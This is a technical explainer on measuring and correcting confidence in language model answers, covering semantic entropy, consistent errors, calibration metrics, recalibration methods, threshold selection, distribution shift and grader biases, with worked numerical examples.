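Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times:

| Answer | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | Paris |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 2 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 1 | Lyon |

The four strings have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.85 bits. The two meanings have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.47 bits. About three quarters of the entropy of the strings came from differences in wording.

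This example uses the share of samples in each group, so the method works even when a service returns no token probabilities. Other versions add up the probabilities of the sampled strings.

A separate language model usually tests whether one answer entails another. Its input must include the question, because the word "Paris" alone doesn't state anything. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, because a detailed answer such as "Paris, on the Seine" usually entails a vaguer one such as "Paris", but not the reverse. All members of a group should mean the same thing, so it is enough to compare a new answer with one member of each group.

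### What the first tests found

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters from OPT, an early open family. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. CoQA's questions are about a given passage. For the largest model, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.9 different meanings when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

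Lowering the sampling temperature made the answers more accurate but less varied. AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a broader test in *Nature*. They used it to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that they change when the model answers again. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The test covered six open models and five datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The average AUROCs over the 30 combinations were:

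| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The improvement over entropy across strings is about 0.10, far larger than most differences between single-response scores. The models wrote full-sentence answers, which leave more room for different wordings than one-word answers do.

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to score individual claims in a long text. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. Resampling whole sentences would not have worked, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their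 career. The method ranked true and false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

### Grouping errors and cost

The score depends on how well the software groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found the grouping was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Some mistakes come from the definition, which requires answers in the same group to entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, and some answers gave the date, 1 October 1998, while others gave only the year. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the software put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. With two full dates and one year, the entropy would be 0.92 bits, although none of the answers conflict.

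*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) replaces the entailment test with distances. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and groups the vectors that are close together. Its scores are competitive with the original method's, with a limited loss in some cases. The main advantage is that a person can inspect how compact and well separated the groups are.

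Taking only a few samples causes another error. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes recent work showing that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low, and a way to correct them. One obvious reason is that the samples miss some meanings. For example, an answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) steers the model towards answers with different meanings to use samples more efficiently, and reports better results on several question-answering tasks.

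Sampling also takes most of the computation. Generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times the computation of generating one, while the entailment model is usually much smaller than the model that generates the answers. A probe can avoid the extra samples by estimating semantic entropy from hidden states. For short answers, first-token confidence is another alternative that takes little computation.

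In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) argues that very small models need semantic entropy because their token probabilities are useless. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sending questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, but typically used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

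The comparison is weak evidence against token probabilities, because the entropy was probably not measured on the distribution that produced the samples. In one example, a model answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had almost all the probability, five samples from the same distribution would nearly always be five Ds. Many of the accuracy figures also come from only 20 to 50 questions.

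Even perfect grouping of answers by meaning would only remove the effect of wording. "Acetaminophen" and "ibuprofen" belong in different groups, so semantic entropy is high when a model alternates between them, even if both are correct. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, confidence derived from semantic entropy fell from 60.8% for questions with one right answer to 45.2% for questions with six. The literature is inconsistent about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* treats it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Farquhar and colleagues say that they don't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

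### The same wrong answer every time

A model can also be wrong when its distribution is narrow. If it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 as the capital of Australia, nearly every sample will say Sydney. Semantic entropy, like token entropy and every other measure of spread, doesn't depend on which answer gets the probability, so more samples or better grouping can't reveal the error. *Position* (2026) centres its criticism of uncertainty research on this problem, arguing that the main methods measure a model's self-consistency and often treat it as correctness.

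Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how the number of these errors changes with model size. They counted an error as consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as that answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much less common, but the number of consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

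The number of errors on which all 15 samples agree depends partly on the temperature. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.94 and 0.06, so all 15 samples would give the wrong answer about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, they would do so only about 4% of the time. The original probabilities may therefore have shown doubt about some of these errors.

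Tan and colleagues then tested four detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the two datasets, with each kind of error compared separately against right answers:

| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average logprob | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
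| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was often worse than chance on consistent errors, which makes sense because these errors by definition hardly vary between samples, while some right answers do. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a consistent error if the model gave its own words a low probability. The average logprob did slightly better than semantic entropy in most cases but was still weak.

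A different model is more useful because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made one. In the last row of the table, a second model reads the answer, and a probe on that model's hidden states contributes to the score. This improved detection for every combination of model and dataset.

Common misconceptions are a likely source of consistent errors, since models can learn them from their training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. With five samples per question, its AUROC was only 0.58. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 compared with 0.060), but both averages were close to zero.

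### Repeating a candidate answer

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. A wide distribution after "Vänern is the largest lake in" suggests ignorance, because there is essentially one correct continuation, but a wide distribution is natural after "Vänern is", which could continue in many ways. One way to tell whether a wide distribution comes from ignorance is to give the model a possible answer and see whether its distribution changes.

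Their test works on one token at a time:

1. Take the most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, write the sentence with that token added, then a marker that separates documents, then the original unfinished sentence again.
3. Run the model on this longer text and compute the entropy of its new distribution.
4. Keep the lowest entropy from all the candidates.

A low result means at least one candidate made the distribution narrow. The idea is that a model is more likely to copy a suggested token when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are reasonable.

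Ahdritz and colleagues first checked this with a small model trained on artificial questions. Some questions had a fixed answer, others had a new random answer each time, and a label showed which kind each question was. Before seeing a suggested answer, the model split its probability about evenly for both kinds. Repeating the question with a suggested answer shifted probability towards that answer only for questions with a fixed answer. This happened even when the suggested answer was wrong, so the test can show that the model doesn't know the answer, but not what the answer is.

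For real text, they used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. They selected tokens in new Wikipedia articles where a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If a 30-billion-parameter model had an entropy near zero at the same token, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model was about as uncertain, they counted it as aleatoric. The test separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the smaller model's original entropy.

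The method is far from reliable. The larger model may also lack the relevant fact, in which case the label is wrong. The experiment left out cases between the two extremes. In a separate comparison, removing the marker between documents lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. On Pythia, another family of open models, the test scored only 0.53 to 0.54, no better than the original entropy.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from how sensitive the output is to the model's parameters, rather than by changing the prompt. On TruthfulQA, this estimate predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for the method's aleatoric estimate and 0.63 for the two combined.

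## Testing calibration, correcting it and choosing a threshold

Before relying on a confidence score, a user has to check it against answers known to be right or wrong. Developers rarely publish such a comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Even a published figure would be of limited use, because calibration depends on the questions, the prompt and how the user computes the score.

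### Running the test

The test needs a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer:

1. Collect questions like the ones the system will receive in use.
2. Have the model answer them with the same prompt and settings as in use, and compute the score for each answer.
3. Label each answer as right or wrong.
4. Group the answers into bins with similar scores, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers.

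Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and only three different scores occur:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Here the point for 0.55 is on the diagonal, the one for 0.75 is slightly below it, and the one for 0.95 is well below. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so it is best to plot the counts as well. With only 20 answers at 0.55, the true accuracy there could plausibly be from 34% to 74%.

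ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09.

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

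A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.9025. The average in the example is 0.2045. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, its overall accuracy, would do slightly better, at 0.2016.

Pairing each of the 72 right answers with each of the 28 wrong ones gives 2,016 pairs for computing AUROC. The right answer has the higher score in 909 pairs, and the two are tied in 688. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.62, only a little better than chance.

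Each measure misses something:

- **ECE** ignores ranking. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a model can get a deceptively low ECE by being very confident in every answer.
- **The Brier score** reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor value doesn't show which one is at fault. In the example, replacing each score with its group's true accuracy would only lower the Brier score from 0.2045 to 0.1925. Most of what remains comes from the scores' weak ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.
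- **AUROC** ignores the numbers themselves. Halving every score would leave it at 0.62, although the model would then be badly underconfident.

### What calibrated probabilities are good for

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold either accepts all its answers or rejects all of them, so the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

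ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates the difference with an image classifier that is right on half of its images. The table compares four possible confidence scores, each of which divides the images into two equal halves:

| Confidence in each half | Accuracy in each half | Calibrated? | Accuracy if it answers only the higher-scoring half |
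|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | Yes | No higher-scoring half |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

The uncalibrated score in the last row is as useful for finding errors as the calibrated one above it, but its values are misleading if taken literally. A user who wanted 80% accuracy might accept every image because the average confidence is 0.8, and would get 50% accuracy.

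The main use of calibrated probabilities is to predict averages without new labels. If a calibrated model answers 10,000 new questions with an average confidence of 0.83, about 8,300 of the answers should be right. The user can also calculate a threshold directly from the costs of mistakes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining to answer is worth nothing. Answering pays off on average when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means

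p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the threshold is 0.8. This calculation goes wrong when the scores are uncalibrated. In the worked example, the 50 answers scored at 0.95 would gain the user 37.5 points if the scores were accurate. But only 40 of them are right, and the 40 points they gain are cancelled by the 40 points lost on the 10 wrong answers.

Calibration is less informative about any particular answer, because it averages over all answers with the same score. For example, the answers scored 0.8 could be split equally between history questions, with 95% correct, and law questions, with 65% correct. The group would be calibrated, but 0.8 would understate the model's accuracy on the history questions and overstate it on the law questions.

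If labelled answers are available, an uncalibrated score is enough for setting a threshold. The labels show the accuracy above any threshold, whatever the scale of the score.

### Choosing a threshold

In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes both at every threshold and plots them as a risk–coverage curve. A smaller area under the curve means fewer errors across the range of thresholds.

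The 100 answers from the example give these options:

| Answer only above | Questions answered | Accuracy | Errors let through | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 72% | 28 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 76% | 19 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 32 |

Answering only when confidence is above 0.6 raises accuracy from 72% to about 76% but leaves 20 questions unanswered, including 11 that the model had answered correctly. This is probably worthwhile if a person can easily check those questions. No threshold reaches 90% accuracy, even though half of the answers have a confidence of 0.95.

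The error rate measured above a threshold is also an estimate. If the user requires an error rate of at most 25%, the threshold of 0.6 passes, with 19 errors in 80 answers (23.75%). But with so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be from 16% to 34%.

Searching for the best threshold can make its measured error rate misleadingly low. Suppose the rule is to take the lowest threshold whose measured error rate meets the target. The error rate can go up and down as the threshold falls, because each additional answer may be right or wrong, so the search can stop just after a lucky run of right answers. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact counterexample in which a rule of this kind misses its target on new questions from the same source. Their method uses separate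 labelled sets for proposing thresholds, for certifying one that is safely within the target, and for a limited search around it. The method is cautious, and when the certified threshold is only just within the target, it can accept few additional answers or none. A simpler precaution is to choose the threshold on one half of the labelled answers and measure its error rate on the other half.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

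If the scores rank answers well but have the wrong values, a user can correct the values without retraining the model. The usual methods fit a formula to labelled answers and apply it to new scores.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by a number T, as the temperature setting does during generation, but chooses T to match the labels. If p_T is the probability after this division, the best T is the one that minimises the average negative logprob of the correct option:

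L(T) = −(1/n) × Σ log p_T(correct option)

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for calibrating neural networks, but the formula is older. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a statistical test of calibration that Cox published in 1958. They also show that raising every option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer as dividing the logits by T, so logprobs are enough if the service returns them for all the options.

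For the 100 yes-or-no answers, the best T is about 2. With two options, setting T to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, so the corrected confidence is 0.81.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, and works with any score s that is meant to predict whether an answer is right:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here q is the corrected confidence. Platt scaling suits free-text answers because it needs only one score per answer and no list of options. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), for example, uses temperature scaling for image classifiers and Platt scaling for language models.

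**Isotonic regression** doesn't assume any particular curve. It finds the step function f that minimises

Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

under the single condition that f never decreases as the score rises.

The table shows all three methods fitted to the example. For Platt scaling, s is the logarithm of the odds, and the fitted values are a = 0.40 and b = 0.26.

| Original confidence | Accuracy | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
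|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 55% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| ECE (0.09 before) | | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

Isotonic regression reaches an ECE of zero because it reproduces the accuracy of each group in the data it was fitted on, including the group with only 20 answers. It would do worse on new questions. ECE after a correction is informative only when measured on answers that were not used to fit the correction.

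None of these corrections improves the ranking here, so AUROC is still 0.62. They do change the scores, so any threshold has to change too. After temperature scaling, a threshold of 0.55 accepts the same 80 answers as 0.6 did before.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by top probability, although each question's top option stays the same. Suppose one question has options at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has one option at 0.48 and 52 options at 0.01 each. At T = 2, the top probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 become 0.47 and 0.12. At T = 0.5, they become 0.51 and 0.98, which reverses their order.

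Guo and colleagues compared the methods on image and document classifiers. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A much more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, overfitted the labelled examples and raised ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling was the best method overall on images and about as good as the others on documents. On one set of news articles, where ECE started at only 0.85%, temperature scaling made it slightly worse.

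### How many labels a correction needs

The labelled sets in that comparison ranged from 872 film-review excerpts to 25,000 images. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) derives how the number of labels needed depends on ε, the calibration error the user will tolerate. For temperature and Platt scaling, the number is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. This assumes that the scaling formula can fit the true relationship between score and accuracy. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, needs a number proportional to B/ε², where B is the number of bins, so 20 bins need roughly 20 times as many labels as scaling. The paper proposes fitting a curve first and then averaging its values within bins. This method needs far fewer labels than histogram binning, and the user can measure the calibration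 error that remains.

A small or easy labelled set can also make temperature scaling fail. If the model gets every labelled question right, the best T is zero, which gives every new answer 100% confidence. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either smoothing the fit slightly or keeping T at 1 or above, so that the correction can't increase confidence.

Some confidence scores carry too little information for recalibration to help. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that temperature scaling failed, and notes that the method redistributes probability but can't make scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones if they don't already. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models put nearly all the probability on one answer token. The gaps between logits were so large that the differences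 from one question to the next were mostly noise. A higher temperature would lower these scores without making them more informative.

### When the questions change

A correction is fitted to the relationship between scores and accuracy on the labelled questions. It works on new questions only if that relationship stays the same, which Guo and colleagues state as an assumption of all the methods they tested. Suppose the model in the example is given questions on a harder subject, where its answers at 0.95 are right 50% of the time. Temperature scaling still turns 0.95 into 0.81, so the corrected score overstates accuracy by 31 percentage points.

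Llama-3.1-8B's average token probability was fairly well calibrated on GSM8K but far too high on GSMHard. A temperature fitted on GSM8K would have changed the scores very little, so the error on GSMHard would have remained.

A correction can also push scores in the wrong direction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two networks that detect lung conditions in chest X-rays. Both were underconfident on the first dataset, so the best temperatures were below 1 (0.75 to 0.82), which raised confidence. On X-rays from a second dataset, the same temperatures didn't consistently improve ECE and raised the networks' confidence in wrong predictions.

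Language models show similar problems:

- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly removed Mistral-7B's overconfidence on questions from outside the original set.
- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) moved corrections between two sets of mathematics problems. The version that used token probabilities did worse than the uncorrected probabilities. The best version, based on a different signal, did transfer. Between groups of languages, for example, it had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities.
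- In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a calibrated filter accepted answers above 0.65, which should keep the error rate below 35%. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA it was 23%, but on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it was 63%.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration deteriorated on unfamiliar data even where accuracy partly held up, so accuracy alone may not reveal the problem. The practical answer is to keep labelling a small sample of questions from actual use and to test calibration separately for each important type of question. When the type changes, a hundred labels from the new type may well be more useful than thousands from the old one.

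### Using a threshold to trigger self-correction

A threshold only flags doubtful answers, so its benefit depends on what the system does with them. Having the model try again can lower accuracy. In the worked example, 11 of the 20 answers below 0.6 are right. If new attempts at those questions are right 45% of the time, only 9 will be right, and overall accuracy will fall from 72% to 70%.

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, found that this happens in practice. They tested three small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters on 31 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and 155 harder tasks from BigCodeBench. A probe estimated the semantic entropy of each program from the model's hidden states. If the estimate was above a threshold, the model wrote new programs until one had an estimate below it, with a limit of five attempts. For comparison,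 a second system retried until a program passed its tests, with the same limit.

| Model | Benchmark | First attempt | Retries triggered by uncertainty | Retries triggered by failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
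| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

Uncertainty-triggered retries lowered accuracy in five of the six cases and took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as a single attempt. The first attempt used greedy decoding and the retries used sampling, so the system often replaced a correct program with a less reliable one. Retries raised accuracy only in the case where it started lowest, which had few correct programs to replace.

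The probe's estimates were also weak, with correlations of only −0.20 to −0.48 with correctness on HumanEval. A better signal would flag fewer correct programs, so the experiment doesn't rule out self-correction in general. The HumanEval results are especially uncertain because one problem is worth 3.2 percentage points, and two of the three losses there were only one problem each. The test-triggered retries succeeded partly because of the setup. The system appears to have used the same tests to trigger retries and to decide the final score, so a retry could hardly lower it.

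Rakasi and colleagues also tried changing how the model picked tokens when uncertainty was high, using entropy thresholds from a different code dataset. This lowered accuracy in four of six cases, and they attribute the losses on HumanEval partly to thresholds that didn't transfer. They conclude that uncertainty scores that take little compute are better used to decide when to run a more compute-intensive check, such as a set of tests, than to replace it.

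### Common mistakes

Using too few bins can hide calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model makes equally many predictions at confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and is right 80% of the time at each. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.1, but putting them in one bin gives zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. For one image classifier, 15 bins gave an estimated error of about 0.02, but the true error was at least twice that.

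**Too few labels** inflate ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy always add to it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.05 on the three groups in the worked example, so over half of the 0.09 could be noise. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulated models whose true calibration they knew. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers.

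More bins reveal more detail but leave fewer answers in each, so larger tests should use more bins. One option in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) is the cube root of the number of answers, which gives 4 bins for 100 answers and 10 for 1,000. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers over bins of equal width. They also propose using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, a method that *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies to language models. Choosing bins needs particular care when scores cluster at a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence changed by up to about 13% of its value when the number of bins went from 10 to 20.

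Large tests usually use software to decide which answers are right. If the software makes random mistakes, AUROC moves towards 0.5 for every confidence score. Mistakes that are related to the confidence score are more harmful because they can make a poor score look good.

Answer length is the best-documented cause. A common grader, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Emily Brontë" and an answer passes if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5. "By Emily Brontë" scores 0.8 and passes. "The novel Wuthering Heights was written by Emily Brontë" is also correct, but it scores 0.36 and fails. The product of the token probabilities is also lower for the long answer, so it appears to detect an error, when both scores are lower only because the answer is longer.

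In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. Which score came out best depended on the grader. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores under graders that compare words or sentence embeddings, but it came last when the grader was a language model. Language-model graders also agreed best with people's judgments of 450 answers. This matters for well-known results such as the first tests of semantic entropy, in which Kuhn and colleagues graded answers using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5. Santilli and colleagues recommend a language model as the grader, but suggest checking it against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model to grade answers and compute the confidence score, because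 its mistakes could then affect both.

**Changes in temperature.** A threshold applies only to the settings under which the user chose it. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.7 accepts 80 answers. If the software then reports probabilities adjusted to a temperature of 2, the 30 answers at 0.75 drop to 0.63, and the same threshold accepts only 50.

Conformal prediction uses a calibrated threshold to produce a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested the method when temperature or quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) differed between calibration and use. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the sets contained the right answer 90.1% of the time when the settings matched, 84.2% on average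 when they didn't, and 71.9% for the worst mismatches. Every threshold is therefore worth recording with its model version, prompt, temperature and quantization, and worth retesting when any of them changes.

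## Why next-token training produces calibrated probabilities

A base model's next-token probabilities usually need little correction by temperature scaling after training, because training itself pushes them towards the true frequencies.

### Log loss is lowest at the true frequencies

In training, a base model predicts each token of real text from the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, known as the log loss or cross-entropy.

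Suppose a certain context occurs many times and the same token follows it in a share q of cases. If the model gives that token a probability p, and only one other token is possible, the average loss is

L(p) = −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is proportional to (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p = q. For a token that follows 70% of the time, predicting a probability of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.88 bits, while predicting 0.5 gives 1.00, 0.9 gives 1.10 and 0.99 gives 2.00. Too much confidence lowers the loss a little in the 70% of cases where the token appears and raises it much more in the other 30%.

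With any number of tokens, the average loss is the same sum as the total uncertainty defined earlier:

average log loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

No model can reduce H(q), the entropy of the text itself, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero and p equals q.

### When rescaling the logits no longer helps

No real network matches the true frequencies in every context, but calibration requires much less than that. Suppose we multiply every logit by a number β, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/β. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token y becomes

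loss = −β z_y + log Σⱼ exp(β zⱼ)

At β = 1, the slope of this loss is Σⱼ pⱼ zⱼ − z_y. Each logit equals the token's logprob plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the constants cancel and leave −log p_y − H, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution. Averaged over the text, this gives

slope = average log loss − average entropy

If the loss rises as the logits are scaled up, shrinking them would lower it, so the model is overconfident. If the loss falls, the model is underconfident, and enlarging the logits would help. Once training reaches the point where rescaling the logits can't lower the loss, the slope is zero and the average entropy equals the average log loss.

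In the Australian example, the model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.76 bits. If the text continues with these cities 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the average loss is 1.25 bits, which is higher than the entropy because the model is overconfident. A temperature of about 1.6 would lower the loss to 1.16 bits.

Equal averages are a weak form of calibration, since overconfidence in one kind of text can cancel underconfidence in another. But the same reasoning applies to any adjustment the network could easily learn, such as lowering the top probability whenever it is 0.9. If no such adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated at each level of confidence.

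Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that ignored the context and gave every token its overall frequency in English would be calibrated but nearly useless. The probabilities also reflect how often statements appear in the training text, so if a misconception appears repeatedly in the training documents, the model learns how often it appears there.

The derivation also assumes a low loss on new text, not only on the training text. A failure of this assumption probably explains why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were so overconfident, even though developers train classifiers with the same kind of loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that developers of classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new images starts to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss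 on new text and stop training before it rises.

### Early tests on answers

When the whole answer is a single token, next-token calibration applies directly to the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the options of multiple-choice questions with letters and read the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

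Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When the model sees the options before answering, different wordings of the same answer no longer compete for probability, and the letter it answers with is only one token. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and the largest model chose that option too rarely even after 20 examples. A model can apparently compare concrete options well without being able to judge each one on its own.

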